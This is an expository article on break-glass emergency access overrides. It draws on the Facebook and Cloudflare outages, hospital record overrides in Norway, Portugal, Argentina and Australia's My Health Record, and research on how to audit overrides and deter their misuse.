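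Facebook's data centers are programmed to stop announcing themselves to the rest of the internet when they lose their connection to the backbone. When this happened, the company's DNS servers became unreachable, although they were still running (Facebook, 2021). DNS turns a name like facebook.com into a numerical address, so without it computers couldn't find the site.

Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centers through the network because it was down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate also relied on DNS. The company's out-of-band connection, a separate way in for when the main network fails, was down too, so Facebook had to send people to the data centers in person. News reports at the time, summarized in Communications of the ACM, said that engineers then couldn't get into the buildings to fix the problem.

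Facebook had a second route, as the guidance recommends, but it failed at the same time as the first. The main obstacle was connectivity rather than permission, and an override can't help an engineer whose connection doesn't reach the machine.

### Cloudflare's staff were locked out by their own product

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. It also uses its own products to control what its staff can access, and in late 2025 this slowed its response to two outages.

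The first outage followed a change to database permissions, which engineers made at 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, to manage access more precisely. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how the change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used to detect automated traffic. The file went to every machine in the network, where it was too big for the software that handles web traffic and caused it to crash.

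Cloudflare Access, a product that checks people's logins before they can open internal applications, depended on the same software. For more than an hour and a half, most people who tried to log in through it got an error page, though anyone already logged in could carry on. Many website owners also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings and route around the problem, because the login page relied on a test for human visitors that had stopped working.

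At 13:05, engineers used internal bypasses to move Access and a storage service onto an older version of the traffic software, which reduced the damage. They installed a correct file at 14:30, and everything was working again by 17:06.

The second outage, on December 5, lasted about 25 minutes and affected around 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed, says that in both outages the company's security systems prevented staff from reaching the tools they needed. Some internal systems also depended on others that were down. Cloudflare doesn't estimate how much these problems prolonged the outages. In November, engineers also lost time suspecting an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time.

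Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished the repairs. Before the outages, it said, only a handful of people could use its break-glass routes, which reached a limited set of tools. The company reviewed the tools staff need during an outage and built backup authorization for 18 key services. Small teams practiced using it, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill on April 7, 2026.

### How many people should be able to break the glass?

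Cloudflare's decision to open its emergency routes to more people seems to go against Google's advice. Barrett and colleagues say companies should tightly restrict break-glass access, generally to the reliability team responsible for the system. For companies whose networks never trust a computer just because it is inside the building, they recommend allowing the override only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. They admit that this fallback means trusting computers inside a particular room.

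Both positions make sense given each company's concerns. If only a few people can use the override, there are fewer accounts to steal and fewer people who might use it for convenience. But those few may be asleep, or may not know the system that has broken. Cloudflare had two outages in three weeks in which too little access was a problem, and no reported case of someone abusing its emergency routes.

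Giving emergency access to a larger group is easier to justify if someone reviews every use. Cloudflare's report covers the routes and drills in some detail, but not who reviews the overrides afterwards. Frequent drills make an emergency route more reliable, but over time the 200 people who have practiced it may also come to find it convenient on ordinary days, which is how the hospital overrides became routine.

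Testing is less controversial. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all recommend or practice it, and it's the most direct way to find an emergency route that shares a weakness with the normal one. AWS's *Break glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a migration in which engineers confirmed that the emergency route worked in every affected account before they started, and the migration finished without a lockout. It might have gone well without the testing, but testing first was less disruptive than finding a broken route halfway through would have been.

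### Ways around the checks on new software

Engineers also change production by releasing new software. Before a release reaches customers, a colleague typically reviews the code, automated tests run, and the company installs the release on a few machines to see whether anything breaks. Each of these steps can have a bypass.

Some ways around release checks work like inline overrides. An engineer marks a release as an emergency, gives a reason and skips the tests once. Others are standing bypasses, as when a project requires a colleague to review every change but exempts administrators. An administrator can then put unreviewed code into the product at any time and for any reason, without declaring an emergency or seeing a warning. The exemption may have made sense when somebody set it up, perhaps because the only other reviewer was on vacation, but it doesn't expire on its own.

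Cloudflare's December outage shows how an ordinary shortcut of this kind can do damage. Engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a widely used programming tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They first enlarged a memory buffer, releasing the change gradually. During the release, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off. They made this second change through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds instead of gradually.

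Turning off the testing tool triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and some of Cloudflare's servers began returning errors instead of web pages. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the company's "killswitch", a quick way to disable a misbehaving rule, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type. The tool itself had no effect on customers, so the engineers probably didn't need to turn it off everywhere at once. A gradual release would have let them see the errors on a few servers first.

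Cloudflare's fast system for changing settings was an approved part of its operations, and using it required no claim of urgency, so it was closer to a standing bypass than to an override. Cloudflare later described near-instant changes as useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Its new system releases changes to settings in stages and automatically reverses them if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says this now applies "in most cases", so some changes still go out immediately. A company that defends websites against attacks will sometimes need immediate changes, because customers stay exposed during a slow release.

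An emergency release can still be reviewed. Barrett and colleagues suggest that during an incident, a second engineer could approve the action directly, without going through the normal code review system. This is faster and works even if the review system is down, and it still prevents one person from pushing a change alone.

Google also lets some programs permanently skip the check on where their code came from. It normally requires production software to come from code that a colleague has reviewed, but this would slow down early experiments that involve no sensitive data. Google tries to keep the exempt programs on separate machines from its critical services, to limit what a bad program could reach.

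Google and Cloudflare don't give override rates in these accounts, so nobody can use them to compare engineers with hospital staff. Google calls grants of temporary access "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles but gives no number. Cloudflare mentions more than 50 gradual releases of one system in one week, but not how many changes took the fast route before the repairs. For code review, a company could divide the number of changes made without approval by the total number of changes in the same period, using records it probably already has. Counting administrators' exempt changes separately would show whether they use the exemption for emergencies or routinely.

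## Can anyone review all the overrides afterwards?

No hospital could hire enough people to read every override in logs as large as the Norwegian ones. Australia's national health record has far fewer overrides, and for a time its operator asked the organizations involved about every one. The reviews still achieved little, because some organizations never answered and the operator had no procedure for handling answers that looked wrong.

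### The arithmetic of reading every override

Staff in Central Norway reportedly made about 295,000 overrides in one month. What follows is an illustration based on that figure, since nobody measured how long a review takes or how many of those overrides were misuse.

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each override, the month's log takes about 9,800 hours to review. At roughly 160 working hours a month each, the hospitals would need about 61 full-time reviewers for this task alone. Two minutes is enough to read the reason and glance at the patient's appointments, but not to phone the ward.

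Software could pick out the overrides worth reading. Suppose that 1 override in 1,000 is misuse, and that a detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 5% of everything else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 266 | 29 | 295 |
| Proper use | 14,735 | 279,970 | 294,705 |
| Total | 15,001 | 279,999 | 295,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the flags are actual misuse. Proper overrides outnumber misuse by 999 to 1, so even a decent detector, which wrongly flags only a small share of them, produces far more false flags than correct ones.

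Reading 15,001 flags at two minutes each would take about three people, far fewer than 61. But each flag puts a named colleague under suspicion, so somebody has to investigate it. If each investigation takes half an hour, the hospitals need 47 people, who will investigate about 55 proper overrides for each improper one.

A detector that caught every case of misuse would barely help, because it would add only 29 real cases to the flagged overrides, and under 2% of flags would be real. Reducing false alarms matters much more. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,100 proper overrides.

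The share of flags that are real also depends on how common misuse is. If 1 in 100 overrides were misuse, about 15% of the flags would be real. Reviewers could roughly estimate the rate by reading a random 1% of the log, which would take about 98 hours. They should find around 3 cases if the rate is 1 in 1,000 and around 30 if it is 1 in 100, provided they can recognize misuse.

### Australia had few enough overrides to read

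My Health Record is an online summary of a patient's medicines, allergies, test results and hospital stays. The Australian Digital Health Agency, a government body, runs it. By 2019, after the system had become opt-out, nine in ten Australians had a record. Any registered healthcare organization involved in a patient's care can normally open that patient's record.

Patients can restrict this by setting an access code for the whole record or for particular documents. Staff without the code can override it with an "emergency access" function. The law allows this if they reasonably believe it is necessary because of a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The law also allows emergency access for a serious threat to public health or safety.

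The software asks the user to confirm that the situation meets these conditions, according to guidance from the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2024). The access then lasts five days, so one confirmation covers much more than in Porto, where each override opened a single report.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) found that monthly use of emergency access rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The system became opt-out during that period, which created many more records to open, so the rise alone doesn't show that staff became careless. Emergency access made up only about 0.1% of all access to the system. At two minutes each, one person could read the 205 overrides from March in a day.

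After every override, the agency wrote to the healthcare organization responsible to ask what had happened, and it kept detailed records of the replies. But its written procedure covered only this monitoring and included no steps for assessing replies or following up when none came. Some organizations never answered. Some replies pointed to possible breaches of the law, which both the organization and the agency had a duty to report to the Information Commissioner, but neither had reported any by the time of the audit.

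The Australian National Audit Office concluded that where an organization hadn't replied, the agency could not be sure that the access had respected the patient's privacy. The agency had rated the privacy risk of emergency access, before any safeguards, as "very high".

### What the 8.2% figure measures

The audit also found that patients had set access controls on the record in only 8.2% of emergency accesses. The Australian National Audit Office described these as the cases where staff used the function as intended, and suggested more training.

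The 92% is the share of emergency accesses where there was no lock to override, not the share of emergencies that were false. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may use emergency access on a record that turns out to have no code, and that real emergency adds to the 92%. The 8.2% would include a curious employee who forces open a locked record.

The Australian Digital Health Agency's plan for responding to the audit, *Implementation scope for ANAO recommendations*, gives the figure's narrower meaning. It also explains that the other 92% still needed a justification because staff can't tell before using the function whether the patient has hidden any documents. Someone in a real emergency might reasonably use it just in case.

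Locked records are also rare. In June 2019, only 27,215, or 0.1% of the total, had a code locking the whole record. If staff had used emergency access on patients at random, about 1 use in 1,000 would have involved such a code. But 8.2% of uses, about 1 in 12, involved some kind of access control, so a lock probably did make staff more likely to use the function. At most, the 8.2% shows that the override was usually unnecessary, because someone treating the patient could have opened the record in the normal way.

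### Most clinics didn't know they had used it

By 2022 staff were using the function more. The OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access*, published in June 2024, counted 6,557 uses in 2022, or about 546 a month. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would still take only about 18 hours a month.

The regulator surveyed 150 family doctors' clinics and 150 pharmacies. According to the agency's log, all of them had used emergency access at least once in 2022. Of the 272 that answered at least part of the survey, 222 answered the question about use in 2022, and 145 of those (65%) said they had not used emergency access that year.

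Only 37 respondents gave the right number, and 76% gave one that was too low. Just 28% said they recorded each use of the function, and all but one of those sets of records appeared incomplete. Fewer than 13% reviewed their system access logs. Of the 89 that had a written policy on keeping records of emergency access, almost half said they didn't keep any.

There are innocent explanations. The survey stayed open until late August 2023, so a manager may have had to remember a single click from more than a year earlier. Depending on the software, emergency access may appear as a button, checkbox or drop-down item, and some staff may not have realized what they were choosing. But a manager who checked the log wouldn't have had to rely on memory.

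This result is a problem for the agency's review method, which depended on asking the organization what happened. The agency had the complete log but needed the clinics' knowledge of the patients, and the clinics mostly didn't know there was anything to explain. Google's weekly team reviews avoid this problem because the people who know the work also see the overrides. The agency could get closer to that by regularly sending each clinic a list of its own overrides while someone there still remembers the patients.

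Some patients can do part of the checking themselves, since they know whether they had an emergency. My Health Record lets them opt in to a text message or email when someone uses emergency access on their record. This helps only those who have opted in and are well enough to read the message.

The survey also left out many of the overrides most likely to be genuine. Clinics accounted for 846 of the uses in 2022 and pharmacies for 1,597, together 37% of the total. (The OAIC puts their combined share at 24%, but that matches the pharmacies' share alone.) The rest came from other organizations, including public hospitals, which the regulator has no power to assess in this way. The survey's findings about pharmacies may not apply to emergency departments.

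### Were 5% or 63% of the reasons wrong?

When asked why they used emergency access, only 14 respondents (5%) in the same assessment failed to give any reason that the law allows, but more than 63% didn't select any reason that fits the emergency provision.

Part of the gap arises because the law allows access to a record for several reasons besides an emergency. One is the patient's consent, which 65 respondents cited as a reason. Access may then be lawful, but staff should have asked the patient for the code instead of claiming an emergency. Consent counts as an acceptable reason in the 5% figure but not in the 63% figure.

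A larger part of the difference comes from respondents who gave no reason. Eighty-four said the question didn't apply because their organization didn't use emergency access, and another 16 were unsure why staff used it. Both groups count toward the 63% because they selected no emergency reason, but not toward the 5%, which covers only respondents whose reasons were all unauthorized.

If both percentages refer to all 272 respondents, the numbers work out roughly like this:

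| Answer about reasons | Respondents |
|---|---|
| At least one emergency reason | About 100 |
| Said the organization did not use the function | 84 |
| Unsure why staff used it | 16 |
| Only unauthorized reasons | 14 |
| Everyone else, probably consent without an emergency or no answer | Just under 60 |

Leaving out the 100 respondents who didn't know, somewhat under 60% gave at least one emergency reason.

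Both percentages count organizations, not uses, so neither is a rate of misuse. A pharmacy that used the function 50 times counts the same as one that used it once. Respondents could also select several reasons. Many had underestimated how often their staff used emergency access, so some may have described the function's purpose rather than how their staff used it. The OAIC warns that poor oversight may have led to underreporting of inappropriate use.

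### What happened after the survey

Sixteen organizations told the regulator that they had found actual or possible misuse. The law required them to report it to both the agency and the regulator. Six said they had reported it to the agency, and five said they had reported it to the regulator, which could confirm only three of those reports.

The survey prompted some organizations to review their past use of emergency access. The regulator said it was working with some of them on possible cases of inappropriate access and considering further action on others.

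The OAIC's later reports show little further action. Its *Annual report in relation to digital health 2023–24* (2024) lists four formal findings against healthcare organizations, all for lacking a written access policy that met the rules. Those investigations began in the previous reporting year, and the report does not connect them with emergency access. The regulator ordered three of the organizations to correct their policies, and the fourth had already done so.

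The following year there were no such findings. According to the OAIC's *Digital Health annual report* (2025), the Commissioner had never sought a civil penalty over My Health Record or asked an organization for an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that a court can enforce. Data breach notifications fell from 39 to 18. That could mean that there were fewer breaches or that people noticed and reported fewer of them. The 65% result makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

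The rules have since become somewhat stricter. New rules took effect in April 2026, and their security and record-keeping requirements apply to existing participants from October 1, 2026, according to the Australian Department of Health's *My Health Records legislative instruments* (2026). Small organizations can no longer exempt themselves from security requirements, and everyone has to keep training records for five years.

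According to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *My Health Record participation obligations*, organizations must also keep, for two years, evidence of how they identify the person behind each access. This evidence may include audit logs. The agency recommends checking those logs regularly for unusual access but doesn't say how often.

The RACGP, the professional college for family doctors, advises them in *Emergency access function* to keep detailed notes because the agency audits every use. That may well be true. The agency was already asking about every use in 2019, but it had no way to act on the answers.

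### Software that looks for an innocent explanation

When there are too many accesses to ask about each one, software can try to filter out the ordinary ones first. Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre, computer scientists then at the University of Michigan, proposed this in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). They noticed that the reason for most accesses is already somewhere in the hospital's database. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why the doctor opened the patient's record.

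The software starts with a user and a patient from the access log and looks for a chain of records that connects them. The simplest chain is an appointment. A longer one might link the patient to a doctor, and the doctor to a nurse who works with them. Fabbri and LeFevre call each general pattern an explanation template. Their software finds common templates automatically, and it infers which staff work together from the patients whose records they open. The auditor then reads only the accesses that no template explains.

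This explained more than 94% of accesses in a log from the University of Michigan Health System. Many of those were by users who had already opened the same patient's record. A user's first access to a record is harder to explain and more important, because if it was snooping, the later ones probably were too. In a 2013 follow-up, Fabbri and LeFevre added information on which departments treat which diagnoses, so the software could connect a cancer nurse with a chemotherapy patient. This roughly doubled the number of first accesses it could explain.

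To check that the software wasn't finding an explanation for everything, they also invented accesses that paired staff with patients at random, and measured how often the templates explained those. The test is sensible but easy, because real snoopers look up colleagues, relatives and neighbors rather than random patients. In a small town, a nurse may have both a good explanation and a bad motive.

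Even if the software explains 94% of accesses, reviewers can still have a lot to read. At that rate, about 1.2 million accesses would remain unexplained in Buenos Aires, where staff opened records 20.5 million times in a year.

It would probably do worse on overrides than on accesses in general. The rules in Buenos Aires already gave doctors access when they had an appointment with the patient, so those accesses never needed an override. The pop-up window appeared only for accesses that the simplest explanations had missed. Additional data, such as diagnoses and who works with whom, could explain some of these. But an auditor who relies only on the data behind the access rules will mostly reach the same result as the rules, leaving the overrides unexplained.

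### Software that learns what suspicious access looks like

Another approach is to train software on examples that people have judged. Aziz Boxwala and colleagues tested this on electronic health records in *Using Statistical and Machine Learning to Help Institutions Detect Suspicious Access...* (2011). From two months of logs and other hospital data, they extracted 26 features of each access that might help identify snooping. Privacy officers, who investigate such cases, labeled 1,291 selected accesses as suspicious or appropriate.

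They trained two standard kinds of model, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which scored 0.91 and 0.95. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen suspicious access above a randomly chosen appropriate one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then tried the models on 58 accesses that the hospital had separately investigated and found inappropriate. Logistic regression caught 76% of them and the support vector machine 79%. A simpler baseline method, which had caught 80% of the suspicious accesses in the labeled set, caught none of the 58.

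This is good evidence that models can find misuse that simple methods miss, but it doesn't show that a hospital could handle the false alarms. All 58 accesses were inappropriate, so the test couldn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag appropriate accesses. The labeled set doesn't give a reliable rate either, because suspicious accesses were probably far more common in it than in an ordinary day's log. A model can score well on such a set and still produce mostly false flags in daily use.

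Privacy officers also had to label every example by hand, and Boxwala and colleagues call the small training set an important limitation. A model can only learn the kinds of snooping that officers recognize. A hospital with different departments and software might need to repeat the labeling and training.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the labeling. Boddy, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *Density-Based Outlier Detection for Safeguarding Electronic Patient Record Systems*, used software to search about a million log entries from a specialist hospital in Liverpool for unusual behavior. It found 144 anomalies, which one person could review in about two weeks at half an hour each. But without labels, the researchers couldn't measure how many of the 144 were misuse or how much misuse the software had missed. It could flag a specialist every day for doing an unusual job and miss someone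 who snooped on one neighbor during a normal shift.

Many hospitals use fixed rules to flag patterns that look risky, such as an employee opening the record of a coworker or family member. These accesses can be legitimate, since hospital employees sometimes treat their own colleagues. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2017) tested rules of this kind on about 8 million accesses from one week. Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses.

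It therefore makes sense to combine the methods by looking for a risky pattern first, then removing the cases with an ordinary explanation. This shortens the list without anyone having to label thousands of examples. But it would also clear a nurse who is treating a coworker and reads more of the coworker's chart than the job requires.

These studies tested software on record access in general, not specifically on emergency overrides. An override comes with a stated reason, which ought to make it easier to judge, but only if the reason is specific enough to check against other records. For example, software can check whether a user who typed "I requested this test" did request it, but it has nothing to check if the user typed a single letter.

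### Use the log to repair the rules

A hospital can also reduce the number of overrides it has to review by making fewer of them necessary. Carl Gunter, David Liebovitz and Bradley Malin describe a way to do this in a 2011 article, which they call *Experience-Based Access Management*. They distinguish between the ideal rules, under which everyone could see exactly what they should, and the rules a system enforces. Nobody can write down the ideal rules in advance, but the log shows how people work. Administrators use it to work out what access to expect from each kind of worker, compare that with the enforced rules, and adjust the rules. They repeat the process as the work changes.

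Hospital logs can help identify routine overrides that better access rules might prevent. In Porto, users justified 525 of the 3,071 overrides by saying they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. A rule allowing doctors to read the results of tests they ordered could have prevented these overrides, about 17% of the total. In Buenos Aires, entries about nutrition, referrals and billing made up about 15% of the 3.1 million justifications in a year. Reading those entries at two minutes each would take more than 15,000 hours each year.

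Repairing the rules would also make detection easier. Suppose new rules removed 80% of the proper overrides in the Norwegian illustration and none of the misuse. The same detector would then raise about 3,200 flags instead of 15,000, and about 8% of them would be actual misuse. At half an hour per flag, checking them would take 10 people instead of 47.

The objection is that a log shows what people do, which may not be what they should do. User B in Porto claimed 131 times to belong to the authorized group. An administrator who relied only on the log would add B to the group, making the claim true whether or not B should be a member. Similarly, if enough people on a ward snoop, the log will make snooping look like a normal part of the job.

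Loosening an access rule to reduce overrides can also hide misuse. Once billing staff can open records without an override, a billing clerk who looks up a neighbor no longer appears in the override log. Narrow rules reduce this problem, for example by giving billing staff access only to the billing details of patients with an open invoice. Somebody outside the department should also decide whether the access is justified, since the people who override most have the most to gain from a looser rule.

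### Let people act, then ask for proof

Audit-based compliance control relies mainly on checking actions afterwards. The system logs each action without having to decide in advance whether it is permitted, and an auditor can later require the user to justify it. *Audit-Based Compliance Control* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2007) set out the approach, and *Audit-Based Access Control for Electronic Health Records* (Dekker and Etalle, 2007) applied it to health records.

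The justification is a formal proof that the user was allowed to act. It starts from the written policies and the logged facts, and software can check each step. Suppose a policy lets a treating doctor read a patient's record and extend that permission to a specialist. A specialist who read the record would cite the policy, the evidence that the doctor was treating the patient, and the log entry in which the doctor extended the permission.

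This moves most of the work from the auditor to the user, who knows why the access happened. It also deals with the worst feature of the hospital logs, the nonsense entered in text boxes. Such an entry proves nothing, so an auditor could reject it automatically and ask the user for a better answer.

But a proof can use only recorded facts, and in an emergency the important ones, such as a phone call or the patient's condition, often go unrecorded. A doctor who acted properly may be unable to prove it, so a person still has to judge the case. The method therefore works best for routine, well-documented access, which a hospital could also handle by fixing its rules. Fixing the rules is the better first step for that kind of access, and auditors can then spend their time on the overrides that no sensible rule could have predicted.

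Checking afterwards also can't undo snooping, so its value depends on what happens to people who can't justify their access. Australia's agency asked organizations for a justification every time, but by its own account it had taken no further steps when they gave a bad one or none.

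## How much audit does it take to deter misuse?

An audit deters people only if they expect it to cost them something. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in 1968. A would-be offender compares the gain from an offense with the punishment they can expect, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For a break-glass override, the threat of audit should deter misuse when:

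a × d × P > g

- g is what the misuse is worth to the user, whether in money, revenge or satisfied curiosity.
- a is the chance that someone audits that particular override.
- d is the chance that the auditor recognizes the misuse.
- P is what the penalty would cost the user, in the same units as g.

*Audit Mechanisms for Provable Risk Management and Accountable Data Governance* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2012) cites reports that a hospital employee makes about $50 on average by selling an ordinary person's health record, which gives a value for g. Suppose a hospital audits 1% of overrides and its auditors recognize misuse half the time. The chance of punishment is then 0.5%, so to deter the sale, the penalty has to be worse for the employee than losing $10,000. Losing a job probably is, but a reprimand that feels like losing $500 has an expected cost of only $2.50. To deter the sale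 with such reprimands alone, the hospital would have to audit more than 20% of overrides.

Deterrence depends as much on whether auditors recognize misuse as on how often they audit. If most users give the same vague reason, and auditors therefore recognize only 5% of the misuse they review, the penalty in this example has to exceed $100,000 to deter misuse.

Deterrence depends on how likely users think an audit is and what penalty they expect. Heavy auditing deters nobody if a hospital keeps it secret. A hospital that hardly audits may still deter misuse until users find out. Nobody at the FBI checked exigent letters, so the chance of an audit, a, was close to zero, and even a severe penalty would have had little effect.

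### Habitual snoopers and one-time snoopers

Someone who misuses an override many times has more chances to get caught. If auditors pick overrides at random, the chance of catching a person at least once in n misuses is 1 − (1 − a × d)ⁿ. With a 1% audit rate, it grows like this:

| Misuses | Auditors always recognize misuse | Auditors recognize half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
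| 69 | 50% | 29% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |

A small random audit will therefore probably catch a habitual snooper eventually, but someone who looks up one neighbor out of curiosity has a 99% chance of not being caught. A penalty more than 100 times the gain would still deter that person if they considered it. The gain from satisfying idle curiosity may be small, so the penalty might not need to be very large, but people who act on impulse may not think about penalties at all.

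Deterrence can also weaken when someone misuses overrides repeatedly. Suppose each misuse is worth $40 and has a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty is $5,000 however many misuses the auditors find, and the hospital audits only at the end of the year. One misuse has an expected penalty of $50, which is enough to deter it. A hundred misuses are worth $4,000 but have an expected penalty of only about $3,170, so snooping all year is profitable. The hospital can fix this by auditing more often, or by checking a user's other overrides after finding one misuse and basing the penalty on the total number found.

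### Letting employees raise their own access

Xia Zhao and Eric Johnson applied similar reasoning to companies, where managers often give people too much access to avoid delays. A 2008 study of an investment bank found that 50% to 90% of employees had more access than they should, according to Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash*. Companies also rarely take access away. In large formal organizations, Johnson could predict how long employees had worked there from how much access they had, according to Schneier on Security's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009).

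*Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) proposes giving each employee a base level of access and letting them "escalate" beyond it without waiting for approval, as with an override. The firm later audits escalations and penalizes abuse. Intel, for example, issued "speeding tickets" to violators. The firm also rewards employees so that using data well is in their own interest.

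The reward matters because the basic condition covers only dishonest users. An employee who escalates for a good reason risks an argument with an auditor, while most of the benefit goes to the firm. Without a reward, a cautious employee might leave the data alone and let a business opportunity pass.

Zhao and Johnson use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes also depend on what others do, to show that such a policy can limit both excessive and insufficient access while keeping the firm flexible. Giving employees somewhat more base access than they need can also reduce the cost of control and raise profits.

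This result is mathematical and depends on employees responding to incentives as the model assumes. The model also covers a single round of decisions, so it leaves out the habits and imitation that made hospital overrides routine. Zhao and Johnson advise against using escalation for a firm's most sensitive information, a category that arguably includes many health records. A bank can weigh a data leak against its profits, but much of the harm from a hospital leak falls on the patient.

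### Which overrides should an auditor inspect?

Auditors rarely have time to inspect everything, and some records are more tempting than others. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) treats this as a game between an auditor and an employee. The auditor first commits to a chance of inspecting each access and a penalty for violations, choosing both with the employee's best response in mind. The employee learns both and picks the violation that would benefit them most, or none if the model includes that option.

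This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first. It suits auditing because the scheme still works if everyone knows the rules. The auditor can publish the audit rates but has to choose the individual cases at random.

A simplified example shows how the auditor should divide the work. Suppose staff open 20 celebrity records and 1,000 ordinary ones. Snooping is worth $300 for a celebrity record and $50 for an ordinary one, the penalty is $1,000, and an inspection always recognizes misuse. To deter snooping, the auditor has to inspect 30% of the celebrity accesses and 5% of the ordinary ones, or 56 in total. If the penalty were $1,400, 40 inspections would be enough. Spreading those 40 evenly would cover only about 4% of each group, far too few to deter snooping in the celebrity records.

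Higher penalties can substitute for inspections, but Blocki and colleagues also count the losses that penalties cause the employer. Staff who work in fear may be less productive, and a hospital that fires people has to replace them. The best penalty is therefore not always the harshest one. Including these losses also makes the best combination of penalty and inspection chances harder to calculate, because the two are multiplied together. The main result of *Audit Games* is an efficient method for getting as close as desired to that combination.

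The 2013 model allows only one inspection at a time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several auditors who can each inspect only some accesses, as when managers review only their own staff.

### What the hospital wants from its audit

The 2012 paper by the same group models a hospital that audits its staff repeatedly. It also includes violations that the hospital misses but a patient, whistleblower or regulator discovers. The numbers come partly from industry reports and partly from assumptions. With a gain of $6 per violation, the best policy depends heavily on what an inspection costs:

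| Cost per inspection | Share of accesses inspected | Penalty per violation (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100% | 6.5 |
| $30 | 85% | 7 |
| $50 | 50% | 8 |
| $70 | 20% | 10 |

The maximum penalty represents dismissal, and $10 per violation looks far too low for most hospital staff, so the percentages are not a guide to real audit rates. It is more believable that when inspections are cheap, the hospital can inspect more and punish less.

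The model also shows how a hospital's interests can differ from its patients'. In one example, an employee opens 40 celebrity records and 400 ordinary ones, and the hospital can afford 50 inspections. If outsiders discover a breach, it costs the hospital $4,500 for a celebrity record and $90 for an ordinary one. The hospital does best by inspecting 65% of the celebrity accesses and none of the ordinary ones, because the 24 remaining inspections would not deter the employee from opening ordinary records. When Blocki and colleagues require a minimum level of inspection and punishment for both groups, the hospital inspects 20% of the celebrity accesses and 10% of the ordinary ones, and the employee leaves the ordinary records alone.

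They conclude that regulators should raise the cost more for violations that outsiders find than for those hospitals find themselves. If both cost the same, a hospital gains less by looking for violations. This seems sensible, although it might also lead hospitals to try to hide violations from outsiders.

### People who don't calculate

All these models depend on employees knowing the audit rate and penalty and weighing them correctly. Someone who clicks through a warning out of habit or opens an ex-partner's record on impulse isn't doing that.

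The 2012 paper partly allows for this. In its model, employees behave rationally most of the time but do something arbitrary in 3% of cases, such as losing a laptop full of records. This gives the hospital a reason to inspect more than deterrence requires, because some violations will happen anyway and it is better to find them before anyone else does. When an employee's gain from a violation is larger than any penalty, the hospital does best in the model to drop the penalty and inspect only to limit the damage, as long as the violations are not too harmful. An employee about to leave for another job might be an example, since the threat of dismissal means little to them.

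The models fit some other cases badly. When a criminal uses a stolen login, the login's owner gets the blame and the penalty. The 2012 model excludes employees who collude, such as two clerks who look up each other's neighbors. It also assumes that inspections always recognize a violation, whereas in the hospital logs recognizing misuse was the hardest part.

Newer research still mostly concerns people who weigh the consequences before acting. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) covers one auditor facing many different parties, where several stable outcomes are possible. It designs an audit that performs acceptably even in the worst of these outcomes and doesn't rely on everyone telling the truth. This design protects better against clever cheating but does little about impulsive behavior.

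### Warning people before they look

An auditor can also use the warning window to help deter misuse. Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced a break-the-glass policy in 2018 for the records of celebrities and public figures. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe the policy and argue that a hospital could do better by choosing when to warn and coordinating the warnings with its audits.

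Suppose snoopers turn back only if they face at least a 20% chance of audit, but the hospital can audit only 10% of suspicious accesses. If it spreads the audits evenly, nobody turns back. Instead, it could warn half of the users at random, audit 20% of the accesses that got a warning and ignore the rest. It would need no more audits, but a calculating snooper would give up whenever the warning appeared, which would stop half the attempts.

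Yan and colleagues developed a method that makes this choice for each suspicious access as it happens, based on the remaining audit budget and the number of alerts likely to follow. They tested it on more than 10 million real accesses at Vanderbilt, which included over 26,000 alerts. Their method consistently gave the auditor better results than methods without warnings. But the snoopers' reactions came from the model, so the test doesn't show how real employees would behave.

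Honest users see the warnings too, and some may give up on a record they need. The method counts this as a loss to the auditor, which is an advantage over models that count only missed violations. A hospital would have to measure this loss before using the method, which is hard because abandoned attempts can go unexplained, as they did in Porto.

### What happened when a hospital emailed the snoopers

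A trial at a large American academic medical center gives more direct evidence about real employees. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) follows 444 employees whom monitoring software flagged for opening records without authorization between January and July 2018. The hospital later confirmed that none of the accesses were for work or authorized by the patient.

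The hospital emailed a randomly selected 219 of these employees on the night of the access to tell them that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorized access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, to keep the comparison fair.

| | Email warning | No email |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
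| Employees who did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |

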